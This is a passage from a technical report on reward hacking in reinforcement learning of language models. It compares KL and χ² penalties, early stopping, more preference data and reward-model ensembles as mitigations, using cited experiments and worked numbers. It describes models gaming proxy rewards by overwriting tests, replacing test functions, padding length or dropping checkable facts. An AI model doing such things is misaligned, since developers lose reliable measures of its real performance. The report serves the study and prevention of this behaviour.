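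The formula also explains why a KL penalty with β = 0.3 lowered accuracy so much in the previous section when each problem had its own wrong answer. For the starting distribution that Li and colleagues specify, it predicts an accuracy of about 0.82, and they measured 0.821. The penalty restored the reference model's mix of correct answers and hacks, which was worse than the mix that training would have reached without the penalty.

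A KL penalty should therefore help when training would otherwise make hacks a larger share of rewarded responses than they were in the reference model. That seems likely for an exploit that works on every problem, such as replacing the test function, but may not be true of gaps in individual test suites. Li and colleagues suggest this could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether training amplifies hacking, but they have not tested it on a real language model. Their model has about 100,000 parameters, and it learned the wrong answers from supervised examples rather than discovering them.

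Their results also suggest which errors to fix first. In another experiment, the checker accepted one wrong answer shared across problems and a separate wrong answer for each problem. Removing either kind eliminated the same number of checker errors. At the learning rate they chose with their selection rule, removing the shared answer left accuracy 8 points higher than removing the separate ones. At a learning rate three times as high, the difference was 38 points.

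### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

How well a KL penalty works depends on how quickly a learned reward model's errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), with t > 0, as x grows.

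If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average, then some model achieves an average proxy reward as high as you like with a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as you like. To add at least about c to the average reward, such a model can raise the total probability of responses that score above a very high threshold t to c/t. The KL divergence is then roughly (c/t) · log[(c/t) / p], where p is the reference model's probability of producing a response that scores above t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, this shrinks to zero as t grows.

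For example, suppose the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³, so it scores above 1,000 one time in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a hundred increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Raising the probability of scoring above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the reference model instead scored above t with probability e^(−t), raising the probability of scoring above 1,000 to one in a hundred would increase the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

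In the heavy-tailed case, the true reward V barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference model's level as the KL divergence goes to zero, so nearly all of the gain in measured reward is error. The proof allows the error to depend on the true reward, but it assumes that the reward depends only on the finished response, which is how developers normally score language models.

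The result for light tails is much more encouraging, but it needs more assumptions. If V and X are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the true reward at the KL optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. (The optimum exists at every β only if the tails fall faster than any exponential.) For example, if V and X are normal with variances 1 and σ², the optimum raises the average of V by 1/β and the average of X by σ²/β. True reward therefore has no peak at which to stop, and when σ² = 1, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

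In simulated-preference experiments, the gold reward does peak and then fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and true quality are not independent. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true quality, V, but varies widely only when V is between −1 and 1. Selecting for an extreme proxy reward then mostly selects responses from that middle range. They state that the average of V tends to 0, but it should tend to 1, because a slightly better response can reach the same proxy reward with a slightly smaller error. The true reward stops improving in either case.

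Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, both for random token sequences and for responses from a Llama chat model, although Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A model that used the best one in 1 percent of its responses would gain only about 0.02 in reward, while its KL divergence would increase by more than 13 nats. A stronger search could still find a sequence that gains more reward, and both reward models are now old and small.

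The theorem also shows only that a bad low-KL model exists, not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greatest when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. They argue informally that a model at the cap can still raise its proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme, which lowers quality elsewhere. The problem cannot arise when the reward has an upper limit, as with a test suite that returns 0 or 1. Clipping a learned reward also prevents it, but can remove real differences in quality if the true reward has extreme values, as trading profits do.

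### A χ² penalty in place of KL

The heavy-tailed construction adds little KL divergence, which suggests using a penalty that rises faster when a response becomes far more likely than it was under the reference model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for the χ² divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the trained model's responses. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes 9 to this average and 2.3 to the KL divergence. One that has become a thousand times as likely contributes 999 and 6.9.

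Their argument starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward on ordinary behaviour. They therefore assume that the two rewards have a correlation ρ greater than zero on the behaviour of the base policy, which plays the role of the reference model. From this they prove that

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in proxy reward) / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

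where the σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. If ρ is 0.9, the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation and χ² is 1, then the true reward must have risen by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² is 6, the bound falls slightly below zero and guarantees nothing.

Maximizing the right-hand side gives a training objective, the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²). Unlike β, λ has a theoretical value, which developers could estimate before training by measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

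A χ² penalty also blocks the heavy-tailed construction when the proxy reward has finite variance, because the gain in average proxy reward cannot exceed σ_proxy · √χ². In the example with a tail of 1/t³, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

A χ² penalty does not solve the problem of ties, however. The optimum still multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so a hack and a correct answer with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. This does not contradict the guarantee, because Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the first worked example, the model at β = 0.1 hacks nine times as often as the reference model, but it would not count as reward hacking because it also gives far more correct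 answers.

A KL penalty normally compares the actions that two policies take in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing occupancy measures instead, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that none of a broad class of penalties based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

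For a language model that writes one response to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, so only the choice between χ² and KL matters. They expect the choice of comparison to matter for models that use tools or hold long conversations, where the model's own text does not fully determine what happens next.

The experiments cover traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control, a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five seeds, with each penalty at its best strength. The occupancy columns show the better result from two versions, one comparing situations alone and the other comparing situations and actions together.

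| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.62 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

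Most of the improvement in the pandemic and glucose environments comes from comparing occupancy rather than from replacing KL with χ². In the pandemic environment, KL on occupancy does slightly better than χ². χ² itself has a large advantage only in the gridworld. The paper's main results list 7.07 as the best gridworld score for KL on occupancy, but its appendix reports 7.62 at another penalty strength. The table uses 7.62, which narrows the gap, but χ² still scores higher.

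The search otherwise favored KL penalties. In the four environments other than the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues tried 13 or 14 strengths for each KL penalty and 7 for each χ² penalty, because theory gave a narrower range for χ². For the chatbot, they tried nine of each. They chose every strength by the true reward, so the results reflect ideal tuning. The best χ² penalty on occupancy had λ equal to 0.2 times σ_proxy in all four non-chatbot environments, so developers who scale λ by the proxy reward's spread may have far fewer strengths to try.

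The chatbot experiment is closest to ordinary language-model training. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the gold reward came from one with 8 billion. The medians for the χ² and KL penalties differ by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL seeds. In a separate comparison by a judge model, the median win rate was 52.8 percent for χ² and 51.5 percent for KL, although one of the five KL runs hacked and won only 12 percent of its comparisons. None of the five χ² runs failed this way, but a difference of one run is weak evidence that χ² is more reliable.

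The better argument for χ² is that it is easier to tune. Five of the nine χ² penalty strengths gave a higher gold reward than the base policy, compared with two of the nine for KL. Moving from the best KL setting to the one just below it reduced the reward from 16.81 to 12.73. A developer who can't measure the true reward at every setting would be more likely to choose a useful penalty strength with χ² than with KL.

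### Early stopping as a limit on drift

A model starts with zero KL divergence from the reference model and usually moves further away during training, so stopping early limits the drift even when the objective contains no penalty. In one idealized case, early stopping is equivalent to a KL penalty. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η·r), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t steps, the total factor is exp(tη·r), which matches the KL optimum at β = 1/(tη). Li and colleagues confirmed numerically that 400 steps with η = 0.05 gave the same model as the optimum at β = 0.05.

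Under this idealized training, each row of the first table also describes a checkpoint. With η = 0.05, β = 1 corresponds to step 20 and β = 0.1 to step 200. If the hack scores 0.5 more than the correct answer, accuracy peaks at about step 69, hacks overtake correct answers at about step 92, and accuracy falls to 6.3 percent by step 200. If the rewards are equal, accuracy has no such peak, and stopping early only produces fewer correct answers and fewer hacks, in the same ratio.

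Real updates break the equivalence because plain policy-gradient training changes the odds between equally rewarded responses, and shared weights carry changes from one problem to another. Two models with the same KL divergence can therefore have very different hack rates. The KL optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, so an early-stopped model with the same divergence can at best match it on proxy reward. The early-stopped model may still have higher true reward, as in the multiplication task with separate wrong answers.

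The policy also learns different problems at different speeds. In policy-gradient training where each response's probability can be adjusted freely, the initial gradient toward a correct answer with probability p is p(1 − p) if no other response earns a reward. This is 0.09 for a probability of 10 percent and about 0.01 for 1 percent. Early stopping may therefore leave the policy nearly converged on some problems and barely changed on harder ones. A fixed KL coefficient β instead sets an optimum for each problem, which the policy reaches if training runs long enough.

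However developers limit drift, they also limit how much the hack rate can rise. By Pinsker's inequality, a model that has moved d nats from the reference model has raised its hack rate by at most √(d/2). At 0.02 nats, that is 10 percentage points for any exploit. Useful learning usually requires more drift than this. In the first worked example, reaching 90.9 percent correct answers takes about 2.2 nats, where the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and therefore doesn't constrain the hack rate.

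*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls stopping at a chosen KL divergence a form of implicit KL regularization. It says the formal result about the optimum probably doesn't carry over to early stopping, but that the difference may not matter much in practice, because explicit penalties often give much the same results as stopping at the same KL divergence. Its evidence comes from experiments with simulated preferences.

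## KL penalties, early stopping and more preference data in simulated-preference experiments

Most of the evidence on how far to train against a learned reward model comes from experiments without human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model, so they could measure a stand-in for the true reward as often as they liked. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation, and their specific numbers are out of date. Later studies with newer models have found the same general pattern, in which the gold reward rises, peaks and falls while the proxy reward, given by the learned model, keeps rising.

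### A gold model in place of human raters

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A starting model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues set aside 10 percent for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold reward throughout. They set the starting model's average score to zero and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one.

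They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model's weights stay fixed. The model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence from the starting model has an exact formula,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. The other way was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, with the KL penalty switched off in all but one experiment.

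With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold reward, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The paper calls the coefficients α and β, but this report uses a and b to avoid confusion with the KL penalty's β. For best-of-n, a is the initial gain in gold reward per unit of d. For reinforcement learning, a is instead the gold reward at d = 1, because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at the origin and probably wrong there. In both curves, b measures how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which its scores become unreliable.

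The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when the experiment was run up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the exact form of the other curve is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied that curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

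### Where the gold reward peaks

Early stopping with perfect information would select the top of the curve. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d. With illustrative values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gold reward there is 0.90, so the average response is nearly one standard deviation better than before training. By 148 nats, the whole gain has disappeared.

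For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gold reward of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but this is the peak's location.)

Under the same formula, stopping training at s times the best value of d gives s(1 − log s) times the peak gold reward, whatever the values of a and b.

| KL at stopping, relative to the peak | KL in the example (nats) | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
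|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5 | 0.76 | 85% |
| One half | 10 | 0.85 | 95% |
| At the peak | 20 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Twice | 40 | 0.83 | 92% |
| Four times | 80 | 0.55 | 61% |
| Eight times | 161 | −0.10 | below zero |

Stopping at half or twice the best KL loses less than a tenth of the gain. For larger errors, stopping too late loses much more than stopping too early, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is should stop early.

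### Did the KL penalty do more than stop training sooner?

Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalties using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The runs all followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and those with stronger penalties settled at a lower KL divergence. The researchers therefore describe the penalty's effect on the gold reward as similar to that of early stopping.

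This fits the theory, since the optimal policy under a KL penalty maximizes only the proxy reward among policies with the same KL divergence. In this experiment, the additional proxy reward brought no increase in true reward.

If the result holds in general, early stopping is a baseline that needs less compute than a KL penalty. Checkpoints from one run without a penalty give the whole curve, while a search over β needs a new run for each value. A paper that includes a well-chosen stopping point would then lose little by leaving out the KL sweep.

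However, Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version, which slows the drift from the starting model even without an explicit penalty. They report that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and that they don't know why. The experiment is evidence about one implementation of the KL penalty, and a penalty with other settings might improve the curve itself.

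*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that the penalty helps only near the starting model. The experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion, and a policy with 7 billion. With several KL coefficients, the gold reward rose consistently only within a limited distance of the starting model. The paper's method, which penalizes tokens outside the distribution of the reward model's training data, kept improving at greater distances. This suggests that a limit on KL can rule out good responses that the reward model can score accurately, since distance from the starting model is only a rough guide to where the reward model's scores fail.

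### Three ways to decide when to stop

"Early stopping" can refer to several rules, which need very different information.

| Rule | What developers must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a fixed step | The best step from an earlier, similar run | A new learning rate or reward scale changes how far the model moves per step |
| Stop at a KL budget | The current KL divergence, and a budget from an earlier run | The best budget depends on the reward model, its data and the training method |
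| Stop at the peak of an audited sample | True rewards for a sample of responses from each checkpoint | Noise in a small sample can hide the peak |

Stopping at a fixed step is the easiest rule to apply, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run twice as long as the best one would therefore reach about four times the best KL, where the gain on the fitted curve is only 61 percent of its peak.

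A KL budget corrects for differences in training speed, and there is some evidence that the same budget can be reused across policy sizes. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, although they tried only those two sizes. A budget does not carry over between optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit of 10 nats could be generous for best-of-n but very strict for reinforcement learning. For the same reason, holding KL equal doesn't make a comparison between two training methods fair.

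An audited sample measures the true reward, which is what developers care about, and even a modest audit can help them prevent a collapse if it can't find the exact peak. Suppose they check the true reward of 200 responses at each checkpoint, and the rewards have a standard deviation of one. The average then has a standard error of 0.07, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of 0.10. In the earlier example, the fall from 0.90 to 0.83 at twice the best KL would be too small to distinguish from noise, but it would also do little harm. The fall to 0.55 at four times the best KL would be obvious.

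For best-of-n, one audit is enough to compare every value of n, because the method only selects among responses from the starting model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use this for HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best n from a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n increases or has a single turning point. If it rises at first, a clear fall means that the peak has passed.

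However, the sample has to include enough high-scoring responses. At n = 100, the selected response has a 63 percent chance of coming from the top 1 percent by proxy reward, but a random audit of 200 responses contains only about two of these. In reinforcement learning, the policy starts producing responses that the starting model almost never gave, so developers need a new audit at each checkpoint.

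The proxy reward is a poor substitute for an audit. Dai and colleagues tested constrained PPO, which is meant to hold the proxy reward just below the level where overoptimization begins. The method kept the proxy reward near that level, but the gold reward continued to change.

A simulation in *Critical-State RL* (2026), a study of training models to use tools over several turns, probably makes stopping on the proxy look better than it is. Its proxy is 1 − e^(−θ), where θ grows during training, and the true reward is lower by 0.15·θ. With noisy evaluations, stopping on the true reward ended training after 9.2 steps on average, with a reward of 0.560, while stopping on the proxy took 19.0 steps and gave 0.547. But this proxy flattens out soon after the true reward peaks, so a rule that ends training when the proxy stops improving does so in reasonable time. In Gao and colleagues' experiments,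 the proxy reward kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so the same rule could have continued training far past the peak in true reward.

### More comparisons and larger reward models

A better reward model changes the curve itself, while stopping only chooses a point on it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, one value of a could fit every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so small changes in b have a large effect on it. In the earlier example, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats and raises the gold reward there from 0.90 to 1.07.

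More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients did not follow such a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. Repeated passes over the same data did not help. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655 and a much better gold reward.

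More preference data belongs among the baselines because, if a new method needs extra annotation, its developers could have put the same effort into collecting ordinary comparisons. A fair test compares the method with a plain reward model trained on those added comparisons, with optimization stopped at the point that works best for that model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much that baseline should gain. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each to select among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They recorded the gold reward at the best number of responses, so their results combine more data with ideal stopping.

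The peak gain closely followed a constant plus a multiple of √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variance, compared with 99.0 percent for a curve in log M and only 57 percent for a straight line in M. The first two can't be distinguished at that size, though √log M fit better for the larger proxies. Returns diminish quickly on the fitted curve. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four-fifths as much reward as going from 600 to 6,000, but it takes 270,000 new labels instead of 5,400. Doubling the data from 30,000 to 60,000 adds about a tenth of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000.

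The curve fitted the data from 600 comparisons upwards, which suggests that the earlier threshold near 2,000 comparisons was specific to the GPT-3 experiments. Gao and colleagues had suspected that part of that result was an artifact, because it conflicted with other findings inside OpenAI. They had expected larger reward models to start learning from fewer comparisons, but saw no substantial difference.

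Aouad and colleagues explain the curve with a simple selection problem. Suppose every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only a fraction p of these suit a given prompt. The best of N normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A KL limit of K nats separately restricts the gain to σ√(2K). Together these give

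gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further drift cannot raise the bound. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only about log 10, or 2.3 nats. The bound levels off and never falls, so it explains why more optimization stops helping but not why it does harm.

The result held when label noise reversed a third of the preferences. It also held under exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by the formula for the KL optimum. But Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, and their largest n corresponds to only 8 nats. Reinforcement learning uses KL so differently that their 2.3 nats can't be used as the amount by which to raise its KL budget.

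### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

New comparisons can also come from different responses. In the usual offline set-up, the starting model generates all the responses before training begins. As training continues, the policy generates responses that are not in the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues measured the effect by checking how often the proxy and gold models preferred the same response in a pair. The two models agreed 75.9 percent of the time when the policy's responses stayed within the distribution of the reward model's training data, but only 58.1 percent of the time, not far above chance, when the responses fell outside it.

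The online alternative is to collect new preferences on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own formula. If each of k rounds starts afresh with the same a and b and covers a distance of d/k, the total gold reward becomes

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. Four rounds would turn the peak of 0.90 in the earlier example into 3.6. They did not test this and expected it to fail for large k.

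Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million, and proxy reward models that mostly had 70 million. Each round added gold-labelled comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and most variants were run with eight seeds. After the first round, the gold reward was negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL in the variants that restarted the policy from its original checkpoint each round. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

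Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model four times as many comparisons as in the first round. The variant that used only the newest comparisons is more informative, because its reward model had the same amount of data as in the first round. It still avoided the collapse, which suggests that the source of the data matters as well as the amount, though this variant had only four seeds. It isn't clear how much of the pooled result comes from using newer comparisons rather than more of them. A cleaner test would add a reward model trained on the same total number of comparisons as the pooled one, all from the starting model.

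Restarting the policy from the original checkpoint in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round started out overoptimized and never recovered. Their average gold reward was no higher than zero in the last two rounds. With the smaller proxies, combining the reward models from successive rounds, a form of ensemble, did not clearly beat using only the newest one.

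These results don't directly test Gao and colleagues' prediction, because the best variant discards the distance the policy covered in earlier rounds. Every round also ran for 6,000 steps, and continuing from the previous policy might have done better if each round had stopped near its peak. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for policies that don't restart. A study that uses fresh data as a baseline should therefore tune the stopping point in each round and count the labels among the resources the baseline uses.

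### Flaws that a gold model hides

Gao and colleagues used a gold model that was itself a reward model, with the same architecture as the proxies. They note that the correlation between reward models could keep the results from carrying over to human raters. For example, when the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best answer by proxy reward at n = 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000, the best answer was about potholes damaging passing vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55, so the experiment counted it as an improvement.

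If both reward models give higher scores to long or confident answers, a policy can exploit that bias without lowering the gold reward. The measured peak in gold reward would then come later than the true peak in quality, and a stopping rule tuned to it would allow too much training. Aouad and colleagues reduce this risk by using a gold model based on Llama and proxies from the Qwen family, but models from different families can still learn the same biases from similar data. Human preferences also vary more than a gold model's scores, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, so real comparisons may be less informative than simulated ones.

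The models in these experiments also had no tests to overwrite. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to actively manipulate the reward, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. In the test-overwriting environment of Steering RL Training, a curve fitted to the early steps would have been little help in predicting the exploit that later dominated, because the model had hardly begun to use it. A developer could still stop such a run early, but would need to audit checkpoints for the exploit rather than rely on a KL budget from a chatbot experiment.

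## Reward-model ensembles

A KL penalty restrains the policy even where the reward model is reliable. A reward-model ensemble can be more selective by lowering the reward only where its models disagree. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The way to build an ensemble with the least compute is to fine-tune one pretrained model several times on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data.

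A reward model's training loss depends only on responses that appear in the comparisons. Ensemble members that fit those comparisons well have to score such responses similarly, but the loss does not determine their scores for very different responses, so those scores depend more on the random seed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. Within each group, validation accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But two models with different pretraining seeds agreed on the best of 16 summaries only 39 to 45 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 70 percent for models that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

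Before combining scores, developers also have to put them on a common scale. The loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so one member could score a prompt's responses around 5 and another around −5. The second member would then always give the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small extra loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

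### The mean, the worst case and the variance penalty

With k members giving scores r₁ to r_k, the three common rules are

mean: m = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

worst case: the lowest rᵢ

variance penalty: m − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − m)²,

where λ sets how much disagreement costs. In this made-up example, five members score an honest answer and two hacks, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Member scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
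|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Hack that fools one member | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Hack that fools all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The hack that fools one member beats the honest answer under the mean, because its single score of 4.0 outweighs four low ones. It loses under the other two rules. The variance penalty ranks the honest answer above this hack only if λ is above about 0.10, and that threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ would have to be halved to keep the same ranking. The hack that fools all five members wins under every rule.

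The worst-case rule and the variance penalty can also penalize good answers. When a good answer is unlike anything in the training data, its scores may vary widely across the ensemble, and both methods then lower its reward as they would for a hack.

### Ensembles with simulated preferences

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion. Most ensembles had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Some experiments reversed 25 percent of the preference labels at random, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

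In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30 percent higher than the single-model average when labels were clean, and about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean reward eventually led to overoptimization, but using the worst-case reward or a variance penalty did not.

The 75 percent figure probably overstates the benefit. It compares the methods at n = 12,500, where best-of-n had overoptimized the single reward models, and a developer with one reward model could simply use a smaller n. Khalaf and colleagues study another simple option, soft best-of-n, which samples among the n responses with probabilities that rise with their scores instead of always taking the top one. Tuning how sharply the probabilities rise limits hacking without more reward models, but it requires some true rewards.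 A percentage gain in reward also depends on where the scale puts zero. When Coste and colleagues compared choices prompt by prompt under noisy labels, the ensembles beat the single reward models about 58 percent of the time, and the three rules were within half a percentage point of each other. The 30 percent gain with clean labels is harder to attribute to the choice of n, because they found overoptimization difficult to observe there at all.

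For reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required β = 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward. In the main comparison, the researchers gave every method the β that produced its best final gold reward, so a badly set KL penalty does not explain the ensembles' lead. They did not tune the stopping point in the same way. Their summary results come from the end of training, usually after 3,000 steps, and a single reward model with a well-chosen checkpoint would probably have come closer to the ensembles.

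With noisy labels, the variance among members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, because the policy moved toward responses that some members overrated. The variance penalty limited this shift, and the variance rose by only about 20 percent.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth model usually added little. Training five reward models and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss would not be a safe substitute for an ensemble. In one best-of-n experiment, only the model with the highest validation loss of the five single models did not overoptimize.

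### Varying the pretraining as well

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and pretrained the reward models' base network from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Their evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. They also checked the results for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

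When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat the starting model's output 85.3 percent of the time. Taking the mean score from an ensemble of these models raised this to 87.3 percent when they shared pretraining and to 90.0 percent when their pretraining differed. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single reward models. More cautious ways of combining the scores rarely did much better than the mean.

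The reinforcement learning experiments used the same set of KL coefficients for every scorer, so each can be compared at its best setting. On summarization with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the reward from the evaluator was 1.73 for a single reward model, 2.36 for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 2.37 for one whose members had different pretraining. Tuning the KL penalty alone did not match the ensembles' rewards.

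The results were different for the smallest reward models. At the weakest KL penalty, a single model scored −1.78 and an ensemble with different pretraining scored −0.82. With each at its best penalty, the scores were −0.40 and −0.34. A researcher who tested only the weakest penalty would have credited the ensemble with an improvement that a stronger penalty mostly provides by itself.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also failed to prevent some hacks. In the dialogue task's preference data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In one summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the source. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which left less to get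 wrong. Training against any single member moved the policy in the same direction.

Where data are thin, members trained from different seeds disagree only if they have not all learned the same pattern. Suppose the preferred summaries in the data are slightly longer, and each member learns to add between 0.09 and 0.11 points per sentence. A summary with 16 extra sentences then gains between 1.44 and 1.76 points, so even the lowest score rises sharply, although no training example was that long. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but to underestimate it far from the training data.

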